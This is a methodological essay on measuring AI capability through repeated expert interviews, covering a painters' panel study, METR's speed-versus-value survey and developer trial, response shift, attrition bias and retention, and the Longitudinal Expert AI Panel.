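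Two papers report on the study. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, report the interviews together with a yearly questionnaire of 12 statements, each rated from 0 to 10. *Where Does the Human End?* uses only the interviews. The later paper cites the earlier one and the participants' details match, so both describe the same 17 people and neither is independent evidence for the other. The papers also differ on details that should be the same in both.

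| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interviews | 45–60 minutes | 60–90 minutes |
| Painters per wave | 17, 15, 14, 13, 13 | 17, 15, 15, 14, 14 |
| Listed as dropping out | 4 | 2 |
| One painter's output with AI in 2025 | 3 concept drawings a day | 3 or 4 a day |

The 2025 paper's averages support the later paper's participant counts. Its average rating of 7.57 for 2025 is possible with whole-number answers from 14 people (106/14) but not from 13 (98/13 is 7.54 and 99/13 is 7.62). Its 2023 average of 2.73 fits 15 people but not 14. The paper also includes a 2025 quotation from a painter who, according to its table, left after 2022. Quotations that seem to be the same are worded differently in the two papers, perhaps because the Mandarin interviews were translated a second time. These discrepancies don't change the broad story, but a study that counts completed tasks would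 need better records.

The painters' average agreement with a statement about having a positive attitude to AI in creative work fell from 2.18 in 2021 to 1.20 in 2022, although image generators improved greatly that year. It then rose to 5.07 in 2023 and 8.07 in 2024, before falling to 7.57 in 2025. Another statement was closer to a question about capability: "I think AI can reproduce some aspects of artistic style or expression." Average agreement with it was 0.33 among the 15 painters in 2022 and 6.43 by 2024. The 2022 average seems too low to reflect capability alone, since one of the painters granted that same year that the images might "look polished".

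The interviews suggest that the painters were changing their standards. In 2021, one of them tried some apps for an afternoon and complained that when she asked for a warrior, "the proportions are off", which a better model could fix. A year later she objected that "AI doesn't actually observe anything", which no improvement in the images could have answered. By 2025 another painter found AI drawings "too perfect", and five others also described a sense of monotony. If an interviewer had asked these painters only whether AI met their standard, some might have said no every year, each time for a different reason.

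The meaning of the questions changed as well. In 2021 the painters understood "generative AI" to mean avatar makers, style filters and retouching features in Photoshop. Tools that generate pictures from written descriptions became widely available only later. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "originality" probably meant different things in 2021 and 2025. They also acknowledge that they did not separate changes in attitude from changes in the tools.

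People also responded differently to the same tools. In 2025, five professionals with complete records rated their attitude close to 8 on average, while the hobbyists rated theirs about 6. The professionals had deadlines, clients and colleagues who already used AI. These groups are tiny, but both could use the same generators that year, so the two-point gap can't be due to a difference in the AI's capability.

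The study is more informative about capability where the painters describe particular jobs. In 2024, one painter had AI make background images in a few minutes, and another had it turn a general idea into a rough sketch to show clients. In 2025, a hobbyist let AI lay down the base colours but drew the sketch by hand and corrected the result herself. A coder could tabulate such statements by date and task, though they mostly lack the name of the model and the saved image. The 2025 paper also counts insults such as "ugly" and "trash", which appeared 155 times in the 2022 transcripts and 34 times in 2023. In the later paper, Meng and colleagues treat such word counts only as background, because the number of interviews, their length and the painters' vocabulary all changed.

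### Speed and value

The painter who made three or four drawings a day had once made one a week, which counted as fast at her company. If asked how much faster AI had made her, she could truthfully have said 15 times, based on three drawings a day over a five-day week. But her pay had hardly changed, clients asked for more revisions because she was fast, and she said each piece was now worth less. She would have given a very different answer if asked how much more valuable her work had become.

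METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129 people) and software engineers (87). The median reported gain was 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on which of three questions METR used to measure value. The first was how many months last month's work would have taken without AI if it had to be equally valuable. The second was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third was what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. Answers to the third should have been roughly the inverse of answers to the first, but they were not, which surprised METR. Researchers who switched between these questions from one wave to the next could mistake the difference for a large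 part of a year's progress.

An imaginary researcher shows how speed and value come apart. Before AI, she spent 40 hours a week on her core work. AI doesn't help with that, but it is very good at building interactive dashboards for her data. She now spends 30 hours on core work and ten on dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. Her speed has gone up by a factor of

(30 + 100) / (30 + 10) = 130/40 = 3.25.

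The dashboards are pleasant to have but only as useful to her project as 12 hours of core work. The value of her week has therefore gone up by a factor of

(30 + 12) / 40 = 42/40 = 1.05.

Both figures are correct. If the dashboards would have taken 1,000 hours by hand, her speed would have risen nearly 26-fold and her value would still have risen by 5%.

In a note on how people reallocate their time, METR (2026) calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it cheap and it adds little value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours that each kind of task takes without and with AI, and let x⁰ and x¹ be how many of each a person does before and after AI arrives. Then

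uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰, and uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹.

If people divide their time to get the most value from it, and doing twice as much of every task doubles the value, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. Measuring the old tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time, while measuring the new tasks overstates it because nobody would have chosen them without AI. For the imaginary researcher, the uplift is 1 on the old tasks, 1.05 in value and 3.25 on the new tasks.

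METR's own example has a smaller but still substantial gap. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and writing pieces of code, which take five hours each without AI and one hour with it. The day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code. Her uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR warns that in practice these three figures can fall in a different order, because people may misjudge where AI helps them or spend time learning a tool that won't help them until later.

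Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Months of work had shrunk to minutes, but he had built almost no such software before, which suggests that he had never wanted it much.

The apps and dashboards matter to someone tracking capability because AI can now make them, but using average speed to measure the trend can mislead. Suppose that next year the AI is exactly the same, but the imaginary researcher spends 20 hours on dashboards instead of ten. Those dashboards would have taken 200 hours by hand, so her speed is now (20 + 200)/40 = 5.5 times what it was without AI. Her reported speed has risen from 3.25 to 5.5 only because she changed how she spends her week. Asking about the same tasks in every wave avoids this problem.

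Asking about value corrects for the change in tasks but depends more on the respondent's standard. METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and any of these people can change their minds about what is valuable. Hours are harder to reinterpret, even if people estimate them badly.

METR also asked about other dates, using the same wording each time. The median respondent put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. All three answers come from one wave, so the first is a memory and the last is a forecast, and a belief that AI is steadily improving could produce both. METR notes that the remembered 1.3 is close to the gain of about 32% that developers in its early-2025 trial believed they had at the time, which is some evidence that the memories are accurate. But those developers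 were in fact slower with AI, so people may remember correctly what they believed and still be wrong about what happened.

The sample also limits the survey. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. These respondents may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who know its earlier findings about overestimated gains, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

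METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people. That would show whether those who expected 2.5 times for 2027 report that figure when the year comes. METR could also ask them in 2027 to recall March 2026 and compare their answers with the figure of 2 times they reported then. However, many respondents complained that the questionnaire was too long, so some may not be willing to answer it again.

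### Rating the past again

To correct for a changed standard, Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test in 1979, which asks people to rate the past again by their present standard. Say an engineer gives her AI 6 out of 10 in April and 6 again in October. The interviewer then asks what she would now give the AI she had in April, and she says 3. By her October standard, the AI has improved by three points, but her standard has risen enough to hide the whole improvement.

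Ratings can behave this way in practice. *Back to the future* (2020), a paper on evaluating training programmes, describes participants whose scores fall although their understanding has increased, and calls the existence of the bias undisputed. But the accuracy of the engineer's 3 depends on how well she remembers April. One study of patients states the problem in its title, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, tried to adjust the re-ratings for faulty memory and concluded that memory errors probably affect reports of this kind.

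*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026), a study of patients recovering from knee surgery, states that no valid method exists for separating a changed standard from a faulty memory. The researchers ignored any discrepancy of less than ten points on a 100-point scale, in case it was noise. With AI, the belief that it steadily improves would push most re-ratings in the same direction, so such a threshold would not remove the error. The same doubt applies when Anthropic's staff compare their present use of Claude with what they remember from a year earlier.

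An interviewer can also ask an expert directly whether her standard has changed and why. *Response shifting* (2026) reviews 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods to look for response shift in patients. In all 14, the researchers inferred that it had occurred. Patients revealed it by comparing their health with an earlier state, with that of sicker people or with what they had expected. An engineer who says "for an agent these days, that's poor" is making a similar comparison. Such remarks help explain a change in the ratings, but they can't show how large the shift was. The unanimous result may mean that response shift is common, or that the researchers were too ready to see it.

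### Fixed descriptions and saved outputs

Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes, which don't rely on memory. Each vignette is a short description of an imaginary case that respondents rate in every wave, alongside their own case. For engineers, one vignette might describe a test suite that runs but misses most unusual inputs, another a suite that misses two of them, and a third a suite that misses none.

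Suppose the engineer rates the three vignettes at 3, 5 and 8 in April, and her own AI's work at 6, between the second and the third. In October she rates the same vignettes at 2, 3 and 6, and her AI's work again at 6. Her AI's score hasn't changed, but its work has improved relative to the vignettes, because it is now level with the best of them.

This comparison assumes that the engineer reads the descriptions the same way both times and judges imaginary test suites as strictly as real ones. She may also remember her April ratings and repeat them to seem consistent. A description also contains only what its writer thought of. The microbiologist Anthropic interviewed judged colonies by colours that people have to see, and the painter who objected that AI doesn't observe anything might have rejected any image a vignette could describe.

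Researchers can avoid some of these problems by saving the AI's work in the first wave, along with the expert's instructions and her mark. In the next wave, they show her the same work without the date or the name of the model. This tests Oort's condition directly, because only the wave has changed. Meng and colleagues (2025) make the related recommendation of combining repeated interviews with tests of particular systems.

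If the researchers save the expert's instructions, they can also separate out the effect of her skill. They give her April instructions to the model she uses in October and add the result to the work she marks, say out of 100.

| Work she marks | When she marks it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| April model, April instructions | April | 60 |
| The same work again | October | 45 |
| October model, April instructions | October | 60 |
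| October model, October instructions | October | 70 |

An ordinary pair of interviews would record only the first and last marks, a rise of ten points. The full set divides it up:

70 − 60 = (45 − 60) + (60 − 45) + (70 − 60) = −15 + 15 + 10.

Her stricter standard took away 15 points, the new model added 15, and her better instructions added 10. The fourth source of change, the task, had no effect because it stayed the same throughout.

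The arithmetic does not fully separate the model's contribution from her skill. In April she may have asked for one function at a time because the model could manage no more. The October model could have written the whole module, but she did not request that in her April instructions. Some of the ten points credited to her skill may therefore be due to the AI, and the 15 points are better read as a minimum for the model's contribution.

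All of this also measures progress by the engineer's October standard, because she can't mark October's work as she would have in April. This makes no difference if she has become stricter by the same amount about everything, but if she has redefined the job, the result could depend on which standard is used. Written criteria from the first wave help because a second expert can apply them to the new work.

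Memory is again a problem if the expert recognises the old work. To avoid this, the researchers can divide the saved outputs into two sets and the panel into two random halves. One half marks set A in April and set B in October, and the other half does the reverse. Nobody sees the same piece twice, but the panel marks both sets in both waves. Experts may still guess the age of a piece from its style, for example from the malformed hands in early AI pictures.

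Showing each expert the same outputs twice gives more precise results. If 40 experts judge ten outputs each, there are 400 verdicts per wave. Suppose 40 verdicts change from "completed" to "not completed" and 20 change the other way, so the share of passes falls by five points. The standard error of that fall would be 1.9 points if all the verdicts were independent, or about 3.2 points if changes in the same expert's verdicts had a correlation of 0.2. With only one output per expert, it would be about six points, too large to detect a five-point fall. But judging ten outputs at three minutes each takes half an hour, and some experts will have work they are not allowed to share.

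Saved outputs also don't show how the agent produced them. A finished test suite doesn't show that the agent ignored two instructions or needed an afternoon of supervision. The interviewer still has to ask the expert about this, and her patience may change between waves as much as her standard does.

### Choosing the dates

The painters' yearly interviews were too far apart to show when their opinions changed. Their average attitude rose from 1.20 to 5.07 between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but the ratings don't connect the rise to a particular generator or month. Interviews that are very close together can themselves change the answers, an effect called panel conditioning. *The Rutgers Omnibus Study*, a plan for quarterly surveys about tobacco, reports that this effect is most likely when waves are a month or less apart, and that the evidence for longer gaps is mixed.

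Interviews every six months are a reasonable compromise, but the recurring question asks only about the previous month, so the experts would describe only two months of each year. A mathematician who teaches in one of those months and does research in the other will have given AI different tasks. If the interviews take place in the same two months every year, researchers can compare answers about the same month in different years.

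Readers can also misinterpret a wave of interviews if a large AI release comes between the interviews and their publication. Suppose researchers question a group of young mathematicians in September and publish the answers in late October, and in between an AI company releases solutions to hundreds of open problems. A reader could easily mistake the answers for a reaction to the release, although everyone had answered before it.

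All the answers came before the release, so they make a clean baseline. If half had come afterwards, the average would not have described either period. If the researchers questioned the same people again the following spring, any change in their answers would reflect both the release and everything else that had happened between the interviews.

A new model can come out during any wave of a 40-expert panel, because two interviewers who each conduct two interviews a day need two working weeks to finish. The researchers should put the experts in random order before the first wave and keep that order afterwards. Everyone then has the same interval between interviews, and if a release falls in the middle of a wave, the experts interviewed before and after it differ only by chance. With 20 experts in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 15 points, so only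 a very large effect would be visible. Because the coded data also include the model each expert was using, analysts can later group the answers by model.

Experts interviewed just after an important release would have had little time to try the new model on their own work, so their answers would rely heavily on what they had read about it. Researchers who set the interview dates a year in advance will sometimes interview people a week before a breakthrough, but they will learn about its effects in the next wave of interviews.

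## Who leaves the panel and how that bends the trend

Each new wave includes only the experts who agree to another interview. The loss of panel members between waves is called attrition. The method's fifth premise is that the remaining experts still represent the original panel.

Losing experts does little harm when they leave for reasons unrelated to how well AI works for them, such as parental leave or fieldwork. If ten of the 40 experts leave for such reasons, the other 30 are in effect a random selection from the panel, and the study loses only precision. The standard error of a 40% share rises from 7.7 points to 8.9. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, likewise distinguish random attrition, which shrinks the sample, from non-random attrition, which threatens the validity of the results. The panel's experts are less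 likely than members of ageing studies to die or move into care homes, but they too get busy and lose interest.

### Why experts on AI might leave

At least four reasons for leaving a panel about AI are probably related to the answers.

Sceptics may lose interest in the interviews and drop out. A mathematician who has found AI useless has little to tell an interviewer and may not want to repeat it every six months. If she leaves, the remaining experts report more success on average. Election research suggests that people leave panels more from indifference than from disagreement. According to Wagner and colleagues, people who dropped out of a large American election study were less interested in politics than those who stayed, but in German election panels, supporters of the winning and losing sides were equally likely to return. Sceptics who don't care about AI may therefore be more likely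 to leave than those who enjoy arguing about it.

Heavy users of AI may leave the panel because they are too busy for interviews. When an engineer who supervises six agents at once drops out, the panel loses one of the people with the most to report, and its figure falls. Trials of AI tools can lose similar people, because some developers refuse to work without AI.

Some experts will join AI companies and fall under confidentiality rules. They may have seen the most capable models, including unreleased ones, so losing their answers also lowers the figure. Such experts can stay on the panel and still withhold answers. Murphy and colleagues mention members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel who skip certain questions because they have inside information. An expert who does this still counts as a participant in the wave, although her most informative answers are missing.

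Others will leave their profession because of AI, and this can raise or lower the figure. If an illustrator loses her clients to an image generator that does her work well, the panel loses someone who would have reported a success. If she quits because clients accept images she considers bad, it loses someone who would have reported a failure. Either way, she has no professional work to describe the following month, so the recurring question no longer applies to her. To avoid losing what may be the panel's clearest evidence of what AI can do, the interviewer should speak to her one last time and ask which tasks she lost and whether AI now does them to her standard.

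The departures of sceptics and enthusiasts can partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to do so equally in every wave. A panel might lose its bored sceptics in the first year and its best-informed enthusiasts in the second, when AI companies hire them. The panel's estimate of AI capability would then be too high at first and drift down later.

### How much the figure moves

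Let L be the share of the panel that leaves, S the average answer of the stayers, and D the average answer of the leavers. The average for everyone is

(1 − L)S + LD,

so the stayers' average differs from it by

S − [(1 − L)S + LD] = L(S − D).

The bias is the share lost multiplied by the difference between stayers and leavers.

Suppose 24 of the 40 experts (60%) name a task in the first wave, and ten experts then leave. Of the 30 who stay, 21 had named the task (70%), compared with three of the ten who leave (30%). If everyone who stays gives the same answer in the second wave, the panel's figure still rises from 60% to 70%. This 10-point bias is the share of experts who leave multiplied by the gap between the two groups, 0.25 × (70 − 30).

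Vella and Blincoe's survey of engineers lost about 40% of its respondents. If stayers and leavers differed by the same 40 points, that loss would produce a bias of 16 points. The painters' study kept 13 of its 17 members through all five waves, so its bias would be about nine points.

Researchers can remove this effect from a comparison by leaving the ten out of both waves. If 24 of the 30 stayers name the task in the second wave, the share among stayers has risen from 70% to 80%. Comparing that 80% with the original 60% would give a rise of 20 points, half of it due to the departures. The matched comparison is correct for the 30, but it can't show how the other ten would have answered.

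### Limits on what the leavers could have said

One way to handle the missing answers is to calculate the two extreme cases. The full-panel share in the second wave is 24/40 (60%) if none of the ten leavers would have named the task, and 34/40 (85%) if all of them would have. The share was 60% in the first wave, so the change is between zero and a rise of 25 percentage points.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share lost. A panel of 4,000 that lost a quarter of its members would have the same 25-point range, so recruiting more people at the start does not narrow the range unless a larger share of them stay.

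The range narrows if we assume that AI can repeat any task it has completed once. The three leavers who named the task in the first wave then still count, so at least 27 of the original 40 experts (67.5%) have an AI that can do the task, and the rise is at least 7.5 points. The assumption is reasonable for capability, although a company can withdraw a model or make it worse. It is less safe to assume that the three would have named the task again, because they may have become stricter or may not have needed the task that month.

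It is better to get more answers. An expert who has no time for an interview may still reply to an email that contains only the recurring question. If six of the ten reply and two of them name the task, the full-panel count is between 26 and 30, or 65% to 75%, which cuts the uncertainty from 25 points to ten. The researchers have to assume that people answer an email as they would answer an interviewer, and a one-line reply lacks the details that would let them check it.

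### Weighting

Survey researchers often correct for attrition by weighting, which means counting some stayers as more than one person so that they also stand in for people who left. The panel's first-wave answers can supply the weights. Of the 24 experts who named the task at first, 21 stayed, so each of them counts as 24/21, or about 1.14 people. Of the 16 who did not, nine stayed, and each counts as 16/9, or about 1.78. If 20 of the 21 and four of the nine name the task in the second wave, the estimate for the full panel is

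(20 × 24/21 + 4 × 16/9) / 40 ≈ 75%.

This is a rise of 15 points, versus 10 in the matched comparison, which includes only the experts who stayed. Experts who reported no success in the first wave have the most room to change their answer, and they were more likely to leave, so the matched comparison gives them too little weight.

The table shows how the choice of method affects the result of the same 30 interviews.

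| Treatment of the ten leavers | First wave | Second wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in the first wave only | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Leave them out of both waves | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Assume none would name the task | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Assume they would repeat their first answers | 60% | 67.5% | +7.5 points |
| Weight the stayers by first answer | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
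| Assume all would name the task | 60% | 85% | +25 points |

Weighting works only if leavers would have answered like the stayers who gave the same first answer. This fails if people leave because of something that happened between the waves. An engineer might report a success in April, lose a week's work to a faulty agent in June, and decline the October interview because she is sick of the subject. Weighting would still give her a 20 in 21 chance of reporting another success.

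Even when the assumption holds, 40 people are too few for weighting to work well. The nine stayers who had not named the task represent 16 experts, and if one of them changes her answer, the panel's figure moves by 4.4 points. Chance variation among those nine alone adds about 6.6 points to the standard error. The researchers might also weight by profession, since artists may leave for different reasons than engineers, but four professions and two first answers would make eight groups, averaging fewer than four stayers each. If every sceptical artist leaves, weighting cannot correct for the loss because nobody in that group remains to be weighted.

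### Replacement members

Researchers can also add new random samples, called refreshment samples, to a panel in later waves. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) argues for using them. It develops models for three waves with two such samples, allows for people who skip a wave and come back, and applies the method to an American election poll from 2007–2008.

Nobody in the new sample has had the chance to drop out. If the newcomers come from the same population as the original panel, their answers show what the full panel would say now, apart from chance and any effect of having been interviewed before. A gap between the newcomers and the experts who stayed then suggests that attrition has distorted the panel.

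To combine the two groups, researchers still need an assumption about why people leave. One common assumption is that the chance of staying depends on each of the two answers, but not on their combination. Experts who succeed with AI in April may be more likely to stay, and so may those who succeed in October. But the assumption rules out the possibility that people whose success turned to failure, such as the engineer who lost a week's work, are more likely to leave than the separate effects of their two answers would predict.

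With a small panel, the estimate from newcomers is also very imprecise. Suppose the researchers recruit ten newcomers and six of them name the task, compared with 24 of the 30 stayers. The gap is 20 points, but its standard error is about 17, so it could easily be chance. Pooling both groups gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. This matches the weighted estimate only by coincidence, and it has no clear meaning because attrition has changed only one of the two groups.

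Finding the right newcomers is also hard. Replacing a departing engineer of 45 with another of the same age restores the panel's size and age profile, but not its range of opinion. Few experts accept invitations to studies like this (about 2% of those METR emailed took its survey), and those who do may be unusually interested in AI. If AI enthusiasts replace sceptics who got bored and left, the panel will look complete but remain biased. Recruiting from the current profession also misses people who left it because of AI.

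### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest real example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It collects written forecasts rather than interviews about present capability. It came closest to covering present capability in its first wave, when experts wrote down the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025. In the next wave, panellists forecast how many of them would still consider each limitation serious in 2030. The panel can't show what AI can do, but it does show how a large expert panel loses members and what its organisers can do about it.

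Selection shaped the panel from the start, because people from the AI industry were less likely to take part than policy researchers. Of the 1,640 industry people on the organisers' lists, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 (11%) of the 881 policy researchers. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the original invitation list but only 8% of the experts who answered the first wave.

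The panel is usually described as having 339 experts, which counts everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, so 62 of the 339, or 18%, missed that wave. Some of those 62 may have returned for the third wave or first joined then.

Murphy and colleagues report a larger loss, with the number of experts who completed the survey falling by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. But a 23% fall to 277 in the second wave would mean that about 360 experts had answered the first, which is more than answered any of the three. The percentages make sense if they also include the members of the public and the superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) who take the same surveys. For the experts alone, the paper's figures by field imply a fall of about 5%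 between the second and third waves, ranging from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers. Heavy early losses are common in panel studies, and Wagner and colleagues also describe unusually many refusals in the second wave.

The organisers weight the experts' answers by raking. They adjust the weights to match the invitation list on one characteristic, such as age, then on the next, and repeat until the panel matches on all of them. The characteristics include field, experience, gender, continent, education and employment at a leading AI company. They also include ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, because 28% of respondents had such ties, compared with 14% of the people invited. Raking raised the share of staff from leading AI companies from 8% to 16%, so their answers count roughly double.

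The weights hardly changed the forecasts. In each of the first three waves, the typical effect on the experts' median answer was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. This is reassuring about the listed characteristics, but they don't include the experts' own earlier forecasts. If people who expected slow progress were quicker to leave, these weights would not correct for it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their variables may miss some differences of opinion and that attrition, which they plan to monitor, could affect their ability to measure changing views.

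The panel repeated a question for the first time in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated how likely AI was to reach each level of a scale of social impact by 2040. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports changes for experts and superforecasters using only the 264 who answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

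The rise of 0.20 among those who stayed can't be due to a change in membership, because it compares the same people, but the full original panel might have changed by a different amount. The first three waves included 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, and up to a third of these 399 people are missing from the comparison. If a third of the original experts are missing, the missing experts' average would have had to fall by 0.40 to cancel the rise. Such a large move in the opposite direction from everyone else seems unlikely. It is possible, though, since 11% of those who answered twice lowered their forecast by more than a full level, while 15% raised it by that much.

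Attrition could also decide whether some of the panel's forecasts come true. In the eighth wave, panellists were asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer depends on who is still on the panel. If 45 of 100 panellists agree, the answer is no. But if five of those who agree and 20 of the 55 who don't have left before the vote, 40 of the remaining 75 agree, or 53%, and the answer is yes.

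### Keeping people in

Since every correction is weak with 40 people, it is worth putting more effort into keeping them in the panel. Wagner and colleagues review decades of evidence on how to do this, mostly from surveys of the general population.

How burdensome people find the first interview seems to matter a great deal to whether they stay in the panel. In one study, 72% of people who found the first wave not at all burdensome took part in the second, compared with 52% of those who found it somewhat or very burdensome. The gap was still 19 points in the fourth wave. People who were already reluctant may have been more likely to call the interview burdensome, so making it more pleasant might not close the whole gap.

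Shorter interviews do not always keep more people in a panel. In one study, participation in the next wave rose with the length of the previous interview, up to about two hours, perhaps because people who like a study talk for longer. In another, response rates stayed higher with short surveys every two weeks than with full-length ones every four. Short, frequent surveys about AI would save panel members time but might also change how they use AI, since frequent questions can prompt people to try new tasks.

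Paying experts increases participation, and larger payments generally increase it more, though not in proportion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 for each, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on one. At that rate, two waves of the imaginary panel would cost about $13,000 in fees. A recent study found that raising the payment increased participation only among people who had missed the previous wave, so the researchers should reserve some money for them. A standard fee is least attractive to people whose time is worth the most, and some of the heaviest AI users may be among them. People with little time to spare may respond better to a flexible appointment. In one experiment, letters written specifically for busy people increased their participation.

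The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the same interviewer reduces refusals. One study found that it did among people up to the age of 60 but not among older people, and another found no effect. A separate reason to keep the same interviewer for the panel is that a new interviewer can be enough to shift the answers.

Researchers also lose panel members because they can't find them. In a large American study of older people, participants who had named a friend or relative as a contact were 28 percentage points more likely to respond in 2022 than those who had not. The contacts haven't been shown to cause this, since people who supply a name may be more committed anyway. For experts, a personal email address may be more useful than a relative's contact details. Experts who change jobs lose their work address, and in this panel the new employer could be an AI company.

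Researchers can use the invitation to tell bored sceptics that "AI did nothing useful for me last month" is as valuable an answer as a success. They should keep the wording the same in every wave, because a change could itself create a trend. They should also be careful with feedback, because in one panel, people who had received a poor test score were less likely to take part again. An expert who learns that in October she rejected a piece of AI work she had accepted in April may feel that she has failed a test, so researchers should not share such comparisons until the study ends.

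When an expert misses a wave, researchers often can't tell whether she has left for good, and many people come back if asked. Researchers should therefore invite all 40 experts to every wave, except those who ask them to stop. When an absent expert returns, the interviewer can ask why she missed the last wave. If the usual reason is a deadline or a holiday, the absences were probably harmless, but if several people say they had stopped using AI, the previous wave's figure was probably too high.

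## Hype, expectation and the gap between belief and result

The count can rise because of what the experts have read, even if every expert stays on the panel and keeps the same standard. A hype effect is a change in reports caused by publicity or expectation rather than by a change in the AI. The method's sixth premise is that hype effects neither create nor hide a trend.

Publicity can change what experts notice, what they try and what they are willing to say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI stays the same between two waves of interviews while the news is full of it. In the first wave, 16 of the 40 experts name a certain task. In the second, 22 do, the same rise as in the earlier examples. Two of the additional six name the task because an article prompted them to try it, and the AI succeeded. Another two name it because they have heard that AI is now excellent, and they forget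 the hour they spent repairing its work. The remaining two had succeeded before the first wave but kept quiet until their employers began to boast about using AI.

Only the two experts who forgot the repairs reported something false. The other four gave true answers that were missing from the first wave, so the estimate of current capability becomes more accurate, but the estimate of how much it has changed becomes wrong. An interviewer can catch forgotten repairs by asking to see the output, and can identify new users by asking when they first tried the task. Finding out why someone has become more talkative is harder.

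Professional identity and career interests distort a trend mainly when they change. A biologist who believes no machine can do her work may understate AI's successes in every wave of interviews, but a constant bias cancels out when waves are compared. If she founds a company between two waves to sell AI-designed proteins, her bias changes and no longer cancels out. Stigma lowers what experts report, and it too distorts the trend mainly when it changes.

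### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

To measure how far an expert's belief is from the truth, researchers need both her belief and a measured result for the same work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR collected both from 16 software developers. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

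Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers wrote down how long each job took, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

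| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

According to METR (2026), the confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown may therefore have been small, but the developers' estimate of 20% shorter is far outside the interval. Their estimate had changed by only four percentage points after weeks of work with the tools.

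The developers' forecasts for single jobs tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. The measured result also comes from their own notes of the hours they worked. They went wrong when they compared how long their work had taken with how long it would have taken otherwise. Each developer did eight or nine jobs with AI allowed, on average, and never did the same job twice, so she had no matching job to compare. An interviewer who wants to know about time should therefore ask how many hours a recent job took rather than what percentage of time AI saved.

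The slowdown is odd, because anyone who found AI unhelpful could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues think overoptimism kept the developers using it even though it slowed them down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a task with AI before discarding the result and doing it by hand. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made it seem shorter.

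The slowdown result is out of date, because it comes from tools of the first half of 2025 and a later METR trial with newer ones pointed towards a speed-up. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed down most developers. They studied 16 people who knew their code unusually well, estimated that AI sped up some of them, and expected that better models could reverse the result. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what these experienced developers believed and what had happened still matters for a study that relies on interviews.

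### Whether the error is constant

A developer who misjudges how much time AI saved her can still judge correctly whether it finished a job. The trial did not test reports about whether jobs were finished, but it does suggest that such reports would have had something definite to refer to. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of such jobs right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A developer who has maintained a project for five years can see that the tests are missing, but she cannot tell from the code how long she would have needed without AI.

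Even an error in estimating time would do little harm to a trend if the error stayed the same. The developers believed they were working 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as fast with AI, while the measured figure was 1/1.19 ≈ 0.84, so they overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.49. If the true uplift then grew by half, from 0.84 to 1.26, and that factor held, the reported uplift would also grow by half, from 1.25 to about 1.88. The analyst has to compare ratios, though, because the reported figure would rise by 0.63 and the true one by only 0.42.

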